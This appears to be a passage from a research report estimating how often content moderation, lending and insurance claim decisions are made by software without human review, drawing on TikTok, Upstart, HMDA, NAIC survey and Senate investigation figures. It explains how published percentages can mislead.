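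The 93.8% can't be compared with the 49% from 2023. The new total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The total for the previous half-year was 27.8 million, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), so comments probably make up most of the 112 million. People handled 6.2% of the new total, or about 7 million items. If none of those 7 million were comments, and TikTok removed about 28 million other items as before, software alone decided 75% of the items that weren't comments. If all 7 million were comments, software alone decided 100% of the other items. Comments are short and numerous, and a filter can handle many of them, so the share for videos may well be below 93.8%.

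### Proactive removal is not automated removal

Platforms more often publish the proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. This rate includes videos that a human moderator removed while working through a queue of suspicious ones, so it does not measure automation, although journalists and companies sometimes present it that way.

TikTok's proactive rate rose from 92.4% in the second half of 2020 to 99.5% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 7 percentage points. Over the same period, the share of removals made by software alone rose from 9.3% to 97.4%, an increase of 88 points. The two figures are now close, but using the proactive rate as a substitute for the automated share would have missed almost all of the increase in automation.

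Meta also publishes a proactive rate for Facebook and Instagram. YouTube reports how many of the videos it removed were first detected by automated flagging. This is closer to a count of automated decisions, but it still measures how videos were detected rather than who or what decided to remove them. A proactive rate can also leave out automated removals, because a post that software deletes without human review after a user reports it does not count as proactive.

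On Reddit, volunteer moderators can write rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which removes posts that match them. A count of removals "by moderators" that includes AutoModerator's removals will include many posts that no moderator has seen.

Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that from 2026 it would publish every six months instead of every quarter, to match the timing of its DSA reports. Half-yearly data would make it harder to date a sudden change like TikTok's in early 2026.

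### Posts that stay up

These percentages exclude decisions to keep a video up. In the second quarter of 2026, users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok, and the company removed 0.4% of them. Under the process described in the California filing, software cleared nearly all the others for publication without a person seeing them.

TikTok doesn't publish how many videos its moderators examine. They review videos that the software flags, users report or many people watch, and they leave some of them up, so they must examine more than the 5 million they removed. Even if they examined 50 videos for each one they removed, that would be 250 million, or 0.6% of the videos published. The automation share, measured against all published videos, would therefore be above 99%. It was probably very high in 2020 as well, when moderators made most of the removals.

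The number of videos that software lets through is growing quickly. A year earlier TikTok removed slightly more videos, over 189 million, but that was 0.7% of uploads, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025). Those figures imply about 27 billion uploads, so uploads rose by roughly half in a year. The fall in the removal rate could mean that users broke fewer rules, that TikTok relaxed its enforcement, or that the software missed more. We can't tell which from removal counts, because they leave out harmful videos that nobody catches.

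Human review of popular videos is a partial safeguard. Checking videos after they have gained a large audience covers a very small share of videos but a much larger share of views. TikTok would have to publish that share of views for anyone to know how large it is.

### Appeals

When software removes a post, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. In the California filing, TikTok commits to sending appeals to moderators. In its EU report for late 2023, it said only that appeals "may be sent to moderators". Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, but it does not specify how closely a person has to look at each one.

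Few people appeal. In that quarter, TikTok received 1.59 million appeals in the EU from users and advertisers over removals and limits on livestreaming, about one for every eight items it removed. It decided the median appeal in under five hours.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the law took effect. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. People are more likely to appeal when they believe they did nothing wrong, so the reversal rate for appealed decisions can't be used as the error rate for all decisions. The figures also combine automated and human decisions, so they can't show which kind is wrong more often.

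Suppose that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The error rate for all removals is then

$$e = qr + (1 - q)m$$

where $q$ is the share of removals that users appeal, $r$ is the share of those appeals that succeed, and $m$ is the share of unappealed removals that were wrong. If users appeal 100 of 1,000 removals and win 30 times, $q$ is 10% and $r$ is 30%. If 1% of the 900 unappealed removals were also wrong, the error rate is 3.9%. If 20% of them were, it is 21%. Platforms publish enough to estimate $q$ and $r$, but $m$ requires someone to check a random sample of the removals that nobody contested.

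A company can make its error rate look low by leaving out $m$. In a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TikTok (2026) said it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in late 2025, and offered this as evidence of accuracy. That percentage is $qr$, and if the restorations were right, the error rate is at least that high. The percentage would also fall if TikTok made its appeal button harder to find, even if its removals were no more accurate.

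Error rates also depend on the choice of denominator. For late 2023, TikTok reported a 1.4% error rate for its automated moderation in the EU, ranging from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. It counted decisions that it later overturned as errors. In the same quarter it reversed 945,095 decisions, equal to 7.3% of the items it removed. But TikTok had begun to include milder restrictions in its error rate, such as keeping a video out of the main feed, and it imposed about 61 million of those. Dividing the reversals by removals and restrictions together gives 1.3%, close to the published figure. TikTok warns against direct comparison because some appeals concern decisions from an earlier quarter, but this delay can't account for a fivefold difference.

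TikTok claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and 97.6% for the second half. That would mean the error rate tripled, but the comparison is weak because the second report added comments to the content it covered.

Users who report a post can also appeal when TikTok leaves it up. They filed 221,090 appeals in the EU in late 2023, and TikTok removed 12,976 items as a result, or about one for every 17 appeals. When users appealed against action on their own content, TikTok reversed about six decisions for every ten appeals. TikTok's appeal data can't show whether its decisions to leave posts up were much more reliable or whether it was more reluctant to reverse them, because the company judges both kinds of appeal.

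The DSA provides a partial outside check by letting users take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are an even more selected group, since few people pursue a deleted post that far. The success rate also depends on which cases are counted. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the bodies closed 59 cases in the second half of 2024. They sided against TikTok in 17, sided with it in 13 and ended 29 without a formal decision. TikTok therefore lost 57% of the formal decisions but 29% of all closed cases.

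The worldwide reinstatement rate is still informative about the trend. TikTok restored 3.3% of removed videos in late 2020, when people made nine in ten removals. The rate rose to 4.8%, then fell back to 3.3% in the spring of 2026, when software made nearly all removals. If automation had made removals far less accurate, and users had kept appealing at the same rate, the percentage should have ended higher. TikTok would need to publish worldwide appeal numbers to show whether the latest fall came from better decisions or fewer appeals.

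### Moderators

The number of moderators has fallen much less than the number of removals they make. TikTok had 6,287 moderators for the EU at the end of 2023. The figure was 6,354 in a later report and then fell 9% to 5,807 in December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The site suggests that TikTok may be relying more on AI, which is plausible, but headcount alone can't establish it.

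Moderators have also moved to other work. During 2024, the number of videos they removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% as software took over more of these cases, according to the California filing. TikTok says this benefits moderators by exposing them to less distressing material, and it probably does. MEA Tech Watch's *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that by late 2025 human teams were concentrating more on appeals, expert consultation and fast-moving incidents. A company could therefore keep most of its moderators even as the chance that one of them sees a post before it is removed falls close to zero. These headcounts also end a year before the jump of early 2026, so they can't show whether job cuts accompanied it.

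### Meta's internal risk assessments

Meta has also moved to automate its reviews of new features for privacy and safety risks. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess novel and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as youth risk and AI safety. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automated checks replaced some manual reviews.

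The 90% was an upper limit in Meta's plan, so it doesn't belong in a series of measured shares. These reviews are few compared with the billions of posts that platforms moderate, so automating every review would hardly change a count of decisions. But a single review can determine how a feature affects everyone who uses it. Under the plan, Meta would reduce human review of the design of its services, not only of individual posts.

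## Lenders' disclosures and loan records on automated credit decisions

Few lenders publish how many loans they approve without human review, and lending has no equivalent of the EU's database of platform decisions. The main exception is Upstart, an American company whose software assesses loan applicants for banks and credit unions. Its figures on loans made without human involvement go back to 2017. US mortgage lenders must report whether they used automated underwriting, which is software that assesses whether a loan is an acceptable risk, but the records don't show whether a person reviewed the result.

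### The path of a loan application

Lenders arrange the steps differently, but an online application for a personal loan usually goes like this:

1. The applicant asks for a rate and agrees to a credit check.
2. Software retrieves the applicant's credit report and looks for signs of fraud.
3. A model turns the data into an estimate of risk. A traditional credit score is a single number, while Upstart's model predicts the chance of default or early repayment for each month of the loan.
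4. Fixed rules exclude some applicants whatever their score, for example those whose debts are too large for their income.
5. The software makes an offer, refuses, or refers the case to an underwriter, an employee who judges credit risk.
6. The lender verifies the applicant's identity and income.
7. The applicant signs, and the lender pays out the money.

A person is most likely to be involved at steps 5 and 6. An underwriter may decide a referred case, and other staff may ask for payslips or bank statements and stop the loan if these don't match the application. Refused applicants get a notice instead of an offer. The standard documents that Upstart (2020) listed for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) include a promissory note for approved applicants and an "adverse action notice" for refused ones.

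The lender controls how many applications reach an underwriter. Suppose it approves everyone with an estimated default risk below 5%, refuses everyone above 10% and refers the rest to an underwriter. If a fifth of applicants fall between the two limits, software alone can decide at most 80% of applications. The lender could raise that share without changing its model or its applicants by referring only those between 6% and 8%.

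### Upstart's figures since 2017

In the prospectus for its December 2020 stock-market listing, Upstart defined a loan as fully automated if it went from the first rate request to final funding "with no human involvement". The company calculates these loans as a share, by number, of all loans made through its platform.

The figures for 2017 to 2020 come from the prospectus. Those for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 come from the results Upstart (2026) announced in May, and those for the second quarters come from its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly report. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025). In its own press release for that quarter, Upstart gave the share as "more than 90%". The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded percentages.

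| Period | Loans | Fully automated | Loans per month that involved a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70,457 | 34% | 3,900 |
| 2018 | 114,125 | 53% | 4,500 |
| 2019 | 215,122 | 66% | 6,100 |
| January–September 2020 | 176,983 | 69% | 6,100 |
| January–March 2025 | 240,706 | 92% | 6,400 |
| April–June 2025 | 372,599 | 92% | 9,900 |
| July–September 2025 | 428,000 | 91% | 12,800 |
| January–March 2026 | 425,356 | 91% | 12,800 |
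| April–June 2026 | 558,014 | 91% | 16,700 |

The share of Upstart's loans that involved a person fell from about two in three in 2017 to one in eleven now. Yet people there handle about four times as many loans a month as they did in 2017, because total loans have grown more than thirtyfold. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the number of loans that involved a person roughly doubled, although the automated share fell by only one percentage point.

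### Has the share stopped rising?

Upstart predicted in 2020 that the share would level off in the long term and might fall for a while as the company moved beyond personal loans. The share first rose another 22 points, reaching 91% by the second quarter of 2024, according to Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It has stayed within a point of that level for the two years since.

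The share of loans that are fully automated is too close to 100% to rise much, so the share that still involve a person is a better measure of whether automation has slowed. That share fell from 31% in 2020 to 9% in mid-2024, or by about 27% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 5% by mid-2026, but it was still 9%. Automation has therefore levelled off more than the 100% limit alone would explain.

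Part of the reason may be that Upstart is selling more car loans and home equity lines of credit (which let people borrow against their houses), and these need more checks than personal loans do. In the third quarter of 2025, Fintool put car loans at only $128 million and home equity lines at $72 million, compared with $2.7 billion for personal loans. But products other than unsecured lending grew from 1.6% of Upstart's fee revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 6.2% a year later.

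Even a few such loans could hide further automation of personal loans. Suppose the automated share of personal loans rose from 92% to 93%, while car and home loans grew from 1% to 4% of all loans and their automated share stayed at 50%. The overall share would fall from 92% to 91%, the same change Upstart reported. The company warns that the mix of products can move the percentage, but it doesn't publish the percentage for each product, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

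Upstart's costs are weak evidence that people are doing less work on each loan. Its spending on verifying borrowers and servicing loans rose by 34% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number of new loans rose by 50%, so spending per new loan fell by about 11%. But this spending also covers collecting payments on older loans, and the saving may have come from there.

Upstart has also changed its definition of an automated loan. A personal loan must still reach funding without human involvement, but a car or home loan now counts if software takes it as far as approval, because some local rules and outside parties require human action before the money is paid. This measure excludes Cash Line, Upstart's new revolving credit product, because customers can draw on it repeatedly after a single approval. Upstart includes Cash Line draws in its total number of loans, so the last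 figure in the table above is slightly too high.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, Upstart changed how it defines and calculates the percentage of its loans that are fully automated. It considered the effect immaterial and didn't restate earlier figures, so figures from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. The effect is too small to matter for the rise since 2017, but it could account for the one-point dip from 92% to 91%, so that dip isn't good evidence that human review is returning.

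### What the 91% leaves out

Upstart reports fully automated loans as a percentage of loans made, so the figure doesn't cover refusals. In the first quarter of 2026, 18.5% of the rate inquiries that Upstart considered legitimate led to a loan. Out of every 1,000 inquiries, about 168 became fully automated loans, 17 became loans that involved a person, and 815 did not become loans. Software alone handled between 17% of inquiries, if a person looked at all 815, and 98%, if no person looked at any of them.

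The true figure is probably much closer to 98%, since an online lender has little reason to pay staff to examine everyone who asks for a quote. But many of the 815 will have turned down an offer rather than been refused. Upstart has to notify the people it refuses, so it should be able to publish a separate automation share for them. Instead, it plans to stop reporting the conversion rate from the first quarter of 2027, so outsiders will no longer be able to calculate even this rough range.

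Counting only completed loans also tends to overstate automation among the people Upstart approves, because applicants who have to send in documents and wait are more likely to give up. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 approved applicants, software verifies 800 and staff verify 200. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second complete the process, 480 of the 540 loans, or 89%, will be automated, although software verified only 80% of the applicants.

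The phrase "no human involvement" has also become narrower. In 2026 it means only that Upstart itself required none, and doesn't cover anything done by the bank that makes the loan. Most loans made through Upstart have belonged, at least at first, to a partner bank. Cross River Bank made 89% of Upstart's loans by volume in 2019, and by 2026 Upstart was working with more than 100 banks and credit unions. A bank employee could examine a loan that Upstart counts as fully automated, though this is probably rare because the appeal of the service is speed.

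That gap may soon close. Upstart has conditional approval for a national bank and aims to open it in early 2027, according to Quartr. Pape (2026) reported in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that the new bank will become the "primary originator" of Upstart's loans, displacing the partner banks that are now the lenders of record. "No human involvement required by the Company" would then cover most of the lending decision, including whatever the partner banks used to do, so the series would measure something different under the same wording.

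The 91% figure may understate how often software alone judges credit risk. An employee who checks whether a payslip is genuine can stop a loan, so the check counts as human review, even though the employee isn't judging whether the borrower is a good risk. Upstart doesn't separate the two kinds of work. If human review in most of the remaining 9% of loans consists of document checks, software makes the credit judgment in well over 91% of loans.

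### Credit scores and mortgage software

Automated credit assessment is much older than Upstart. US fair lending rules have distinguished statistical scoring systems from human judgment since the 1970s, and Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989. A lender that used such a score with a fixed cutoff was already making fully automated decisions. No public data series shows how common this was, so Upstart's 34% in 2017 is a baseline only for that company, not for consumer lending as a whole.

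Mortgages followed in the 1990s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. Fannie Mae's is called Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac's was called Loan Prospector. A lender enters the application and the credit report, and the system estimates the risk and checks the loan against the buyer's rules. It then returns a recommendation, such as "approve" or "refer with caution", and a list of documents the lender must collect.

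A favorable recommendation from automated underwriting software means the loan appears to meet the buyer's standards if the information is correct. The lender still decides whether to lend. Its staff typically check income, savings and the property's value, and may find a problem the software could not have detected. A mortgage can therefore go through automated underwriting and also get hours of human review. Counting every such mortgage as a fully automated decision would greatly exaggerate the share of decisions that are automated.

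"Manual underwriting" means that a person, not the software, assesses the borrower's credit risk, usually after the software has declined to recommend approval. The term can mislead, because people also work on the remaining mortgages. The manual share can also change by official decision. In March 2019 the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many borrowers with small deposits or weaker credit, became more cautious about risk and changed its scoring system to refer more high-risk applications to underwriters, so more borrowers got a human assessment.

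### What US mortgage records can show

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most US mortgage lenders to file a record of each application. Since 2018 the record has included the name of any automated underwriting system the lender used and the result it gave, although many small lenders are exempt from these fields. The record also includes the final outcome and, for refusals, the reasons, but it has no field for whether a person examined the case.

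A researcher with the full records can compare the software's recommendations with the lender's decisions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, the software recommends approving 800. The lender rejects 40 of those and approves 50 of the other 200, so it departs from the recommendation in 90 cases, or 9%.

The comparison measures how often the final decision differs from the first system's recommendation, and any automation share from zero to 100% could produce the same result. Underwriters may have closely examined all of the other 91% and agreed with the software. The 90 departures may have occurred without a person intervening, because many lenders have their own, stricter rules, which a second piece of software may apply.

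The public can't make even this comparison, because the CFPB leaves the systems' results and the applicants' credit scores out of the public loan-level files to protect privacy. The files show how many applications went through Desktop Underwriter, but not how many it recommended for approval.

The economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the confidential records to study racial bias. They found that differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and they concluded that risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. Their work shows that the fields are useful for comparing lenders' decisions with those of software that isn't given the applicant's race.

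### Lenders that advertise full automation

Some lenders claim to lend without any human involvement. MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with the technology company Ant Group, describes its small-business lending as the "310" model: three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero human intervention. Taken literally, this means that 100% of these lending decisions are automated. Traditionally, a bank employee would have visited the business or read its accounts.

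MYbank's slogan describes how the product is designed to work. The bank doesn't say which applications the slogan covers, so it isn't clear how it counts applications that its fraud checks stop, or larger loans that need more documents. But MYbank has lent to tens of millions of small businesses, so its practice would heavily influence any worldwide count of credit decisions.

### Human and automated underwriting compared

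Lenders have more reason to keep human review if underwriters make better decisions than software. In an early study from Freddie Mac, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared human underwriters' assessments with those of the Loan Prospector software on mortgages the company had bought in the mid-1990s under programs for lower-income borrowers. The software predicted default more accurately and would have approved many more of the loans.

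Freddie Mac produced the study, and the result favored the company's own product. Its sample was also limited to loans that lenders had already made, so the study couldn't show how rejected applicants would have fared under either method.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams avoided the second problem with an experiment at a car lender that randomly divided about 140,000 applications between human underwriters and an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each, because their interest rates were higher and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The algorithm's advantage was greatest for complex loans and where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's.

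That is strong evidence that this lender could make money by removing human review, but weaker evidence that borrowers would benefit, since part of the extra profit came from charging them more. Automation's advantage on complex loans also casts some doubt on the common assumption that lenders will automate simple cases and keep people for difficult ones.

In another experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and use a software platform to decide how much credit to allow. Letting a randomly chosen group adjust the assessment of the platform's model with a slider improved lending outcomes. These lenders often know their customers personally and may have information that the model lacks, whereas an online lender's employee usually sees little beyond the data already in the file.

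The two experiments are therefore compatible. They suggest that lenders are most likely to drop human review in anonymous consumer lending, where Upstart operates, and more likely to keep it where they have a relationship with the borrower. Both experiments were limited to particular lenders, though, and neither measured how many decisions the whole industry automates.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In all the figures so far, the decision is the lender's approval or refusal. The EU's Court of Justice complicated this on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to disclose and delete data about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

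The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice reasoned that counting only the bank's final step could leave a gap in legal protection, because the credit bureau would not be making a decision and the bank would often be unable to explain the score.

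This makes sense as a legal rule, but it is very hard to use for counting decisions. Suppose SCHUFA sends a bank 1,000 scores, and a bank employee examines every application and has the power to depart from the score. The bank's automation share is zero. But if the bank draws strongly on the score in 600 cases, SCHUFA has made 600 automated decisions under the ruling. Adding SCHUFA's decisions to the bank's would count those 600 applicants twice.

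One lender can also treat a score as the decision while another treats the same score only as information. SCHUFA's records can show how many scores it produced, but not how much weight each lender gave them. To show that, lenders would have to report how often they approved applicants with poor scores and refused those with good ones, and even those figures would be incomplete. A good score doesn't guarantee a loan, so a bank might rely on the score for nearly all its refusals while its staff use real judgment on approvals.

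The lender's decision remains the more practical unit for measuring human review, because it happens once per application and has a definite outcome. But the lender's records will show human review in every case even if staff review the scores only nominally.

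## Processing statistics, regulator surveys and investigations on insurance claims

Insurers have counted automated decisions for longer than most lenders have. US health insurers reported that software alone took 37% of their claims from receipt to payment or refusal in 2002 and 79% in 2011, a process they call auto-adjudication. These percentages combine payments with refusals, but the political and legal disputes over algorithms in insurance are almost entirely about refusals.

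### How software settles a claim

A typical health claim goes through these steps:

1. The clinic sends the insurer a file with codes for the diagnosis and each treatment.
2. Software checks that the patient was insured on the day and that the policy covers this kind of care.
3. It compares the codes with each other and with earlier claims. These checks catch duplicates, treatments that a clinic can't bill together, and treatments that needed approval in advance and didn't get it.
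4. It looks up the price the insurer agreed with the clinic and subtracts the patient's share.
5. It pays the claim, refuses it with a reason code, or "pends" it, which means holding it for an employee to examine.

Fixed rules can do all of this, and insurers were using them long before modern AI.

Some treatments also need prior authorization, in which the insurer decides beforehand, separately from the claim, whether the patient needs the treatment. The trade association America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP) reported in *Prior Authorization* (2025) that 93% of medical claims in commercial plans are not subject to it. The automated share of claims and the automated share of prior authorizations are therefore percentages of very different totals.

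For a simple property or motor claim, such as a stolen bicycle or a cracked windscreen, the customer reports the loss in an app and uploads photographs or receipts. Software checks that the policy covers the event, scores the claim for signs of fraud, estimates the cost and subtracts the part the customer must pay. If the result is below a set limit and the fraud score is low, the software pays the claim. Otherwise the claim goes to an adjuster, an employee who investigates losses. The insurer has more to establish than with a health claim, where the clinic has already described the treatment in standard codes.

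### From 37% to 79%

Managed Healthcare Executive reported that AHIP's surveys of its members found auto-adjudication rates of 37% for 2002, 75% for 2009 and 79% for 2011. The share of claims that needed a person therefore fell from 63% to 21% in nine years, a relative decline of about 11% a year.

Some of this increase came from clinics switching from paper to electronic claims. The electronic share rose from 44% in 2002 to 94% in 2011, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*. RCM101's *Proportion of “Clean” Claims* (2015), a blog post that appears to reproduce an older industry survey, put auto-adjudication at 49% for electronic claims, almost twice the rate for paper. If the paper rate was about 25%, those two rates imply an overall share of 36% in 2002, very close to what AHIP reported. If both rates had stayed the same, the switch would have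 raised the overall share to only 48% by 2011. The other 31 points must have come mostly from insurers automating more of each kind of claim.

The definition in that post is "claims processed without human involvement once they are entered into the processing system". A claim can therefore count as automatic even if a clerk typed it in from paper. This is consistent with this report's definition of a fully automated decision, since typing in a claim isn't reviewing it.

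Claims that insurers send back leave a bigger gap in the statistics. An AHIP survey of 26 insurers, covering one week in late 2005 or soon after, found that they returned one in seven claims as incomplete or incorrect, according to California Healthline's *Most Insurance Claims Filed Electronically*. If software rejects a claim on receipt and the insurer leaves it out of the total number of claims, the statistics omit a decision that delays someone's payment.

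Insurers had a financial reason to automate. In the 2011 survey, an automatically settled claim cost $0.99 to process and a pended claim cost $3.99. The survey covered 453 million claims, so moving one percentage point of them from pended to automatic would have saved about $14 million.

Those costs don't quite fit the 79%, however. The average claim cost $1.36. If every claim had been either automatic or pended, that average would require 88% to be automatic:

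$$\frac{3.99 - 1.36}{3.99 - 0.99} \approx 0.88$$

The 79% is less precise than it looks, perhaps because employees dealt with some claims quickly without pending them, or because the insurers that supplied costs were not the ones that supplied automation rates.

There seems to be no comparable public figure for health insurers since 2011. If the share of claims handled by a person had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would have been under 4% by 2025, but it could have levelled off, as Upstart's automation share did at 91%. The industry still collects this figure. The National Association of Dental Plans asks its members for it in NADP's *Claims Metrics 2025* (2025), separately for electronic, scanned and typed-in claims. The better-known index from CAQH (2024), an industry group that works on health care paperwork, tracks whether transactions are electronic, partly electronic or manual,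 but it isn't a substitute because an employee may still have to read an electronic claim.

### Why the total says little about refusals

Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, refused 20% of all claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Individual insurers refused between 3% and 36% of claims from clinics in their own networks.

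The published auto-adjudication rate doesn't show what share of refusals were automatic. Suppose an insurer refuses 200 of every 1,000 claims and auto-adjudicates 790, the 2011 rate, leaving 210 for people to handle. If people made all 200 refusals, then none of the refusals and 99% of the payments were automatic. If software made all 200, then 100% of the refusals and 74% of the payments were automatic. The published rate is consistent with both extremes and everything in between. Insurers know the actual split because their systems record each claim's outcome and whether an employee handled it.

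Lemonade, a US company that sells home, pet and car insurance online, comes closest to separating automated payments from other automated decisions. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* reports that over 50% of claims are automated and more than 50% are paid instantly. If instant payment means that no employee reviewed the claim first, most of Lemonade's automated decisions could be payments. But the summary defines neither term, and a claim might count as "automated" when software has only collected the details. The presentation is also undated, so the figures don't show a trend.

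Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports 3.3 million customers, 23% more than a year earlier. If customers claim as often as before and half the claims still need a person, employees now handle about 23% more claims than they did a year earlier.

Lemonade probably isn't typical. For its *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026* (2026), the software vendor Decerto asked 20 US claims managers how their companies decide claims. Eleven described a mostly manual process in which an adjuster reviews every claim, six said that software routes the work but people make every meaningful decision, and three used AI to score or flag claims. Twenty people chosen by a vendor can't represent the industry, and Decerto sells automation, so it benefits from showing that insurers use little of it. Still, the answers make it doubtful that property insurers have come close to the 79% that health insurers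 reported 15 years ago.

### What insurers told state regulators

US states regulate most private insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Between 2021 and 2025, groups of states used their legal powers to survey larger insurers about AI. The table combines the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) with figures on current use from the NAIC's health report and John Hilton's coverage of the motor and home surveys.

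| Survey | Who had to answer | Insurers | Use, plan or explore AI in claims | Already use it in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 2021 | Over $75 million in motor premiums | 193 | 80% | 70% |
| Home, 2023 | At least $50 million in home premiums | 194 | 60% | 54% |
| Life, 2023 | At least $250 million in premiums, 10,000 people with term insurance, or a technology-based insurer | 161 | Not published | Not published |
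| Health, 2025 | Over $250 million in premiums, or a large market share | 93 | 54% | 33% |

All these percentages are shares of insurers, not of claims. Each survey happened only once, so none shows a trend. The answers about motor insurance predate the spread of large language models.

Of the 93 health insurers in NAIC's full report, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 50 used AI in claims or intended to, and 31 (33% of all 93) already had it running. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives 62% for AI "in production" in claims adjudication, but this is 31 as a share of the 50 and leaves out the other insurers.

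How insurers use AI matters more than how many have it. In the motor survey, 96 insurers used AI to give adjusters information, 50 to set settlement amounts, 9 to approve claims and none to refuse them (Hilton, 2023, *NAIC survey*). Hilton also reported in *NAIC* that home insurers used AI claims models much less than motor insurers did. Home insurers' most common use of AI in claims was subrogation, which means recovering money from whoever caused the loss.

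Life insurers mostly use AI for marketing and for deciding whom to insure. Hilton (2023) reported in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested* that some of these systems advise people and others are fully automated. Cole and colleagues report that both life and motor insurers use or plan to use AI to approve and refuse insurance applications automatically. Reluctance to automate refusals may therefore be specific to claims, where the customer has already paid for cover.

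The health survey has the most direct question. Regulators asked each insurer what percentage of its AI algorithms act with no human intervention, suggest an answer to a person who decides, or only supply information. Of the 84 insurers that answered, 54 put the first group at 0%, and 27 put it between 0.1% and 5%. Only three gave a figure of 20% or more. Averaged over the 84, with each insurer counted equally, the answers divide as follows:

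| Role of the algorithm | Average share of an insurer's algorithms |
|---|---|
| Acts with no human intervention | 3% |
| Suggests an answer to a person | 31% |
| Supplies information only | 45% |
| Other, mostly not used for decisions | 21% |

These are shares of algorithms, so they don't show that people make 97% of the decisions. The survey also excluded systems that follow fixed rules, which handle most traditional auto-adjudication. A health insurer could truthfully report that none of its AI operates without human review even if its older software settles 80% of claims automatically.

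The 84 answers are also not fully independent. Twenty-one insurers gave exactly 5% for automation, 22 gave exactly 50% for information only, and some written comments appear several times word for word. Companies in the same group probably filed the same response. Some answers conflict. In one table, 18 insurers have AI in production for prior authorization, but in the questions on individual policies, 29 have it in production to review requests for approval.

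Of the 76 surveyed insurers that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval. Only 9 were doing so to review them for denial, and 4 of those had it in production. Several insurers wrote that their vendors may automate approvals but never denials. One described a model that either approves a request or sends it to a person. Insurers have a reason to tell regulators this, but their answers are somewhat more credible because the regulators had agreed not to use the data to judge compliance.

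Better data may come from examinations. In December 2025, the regulators' working group discussed a tool for evaluating insurers' AI, which examiners could use in whole or in part (NAIC 2025). Cole and colleagues propose adding an AI supplement to insurers' annual statements. This would produce yearly data, but the items they suggest, such as whether an insurer uses AI and in which departments, would again yield counts of insurers rather than decisions. The supplement would be far more informative if it also included how many claims were paid, and how many refused, without human review.

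### The Senate investigation

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. In May 2023, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began examining how the three largest providers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, decide prior authorization requests. Its Democratic majority's staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents and published the findings in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

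The report concentrates on post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while introducing several projects to automate its review of requests. In one of them, software found the relevant evidence for a doctor or nurse, who still had to verify it. In tests, this saved six to ten minutes per request. The meeting records of a committee that reviewed another model show faster handling and more refusals. The committee attributed the additional refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

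None of this shows that software refused anyone without human review. If a clinician verified every case, the share of refusals that were automated stayed at zero while the refusal rate doubled. The software may still have changed decisions by choosing what the reviewer saw, and it may have made them more accurate if the missed evidence was real. Other things also changed during this period. naviHealth, a company in the same corporate group, took over the management of post-acute care, and the pandemic may have made the refusal rate unusually low in 2020, the starting year.

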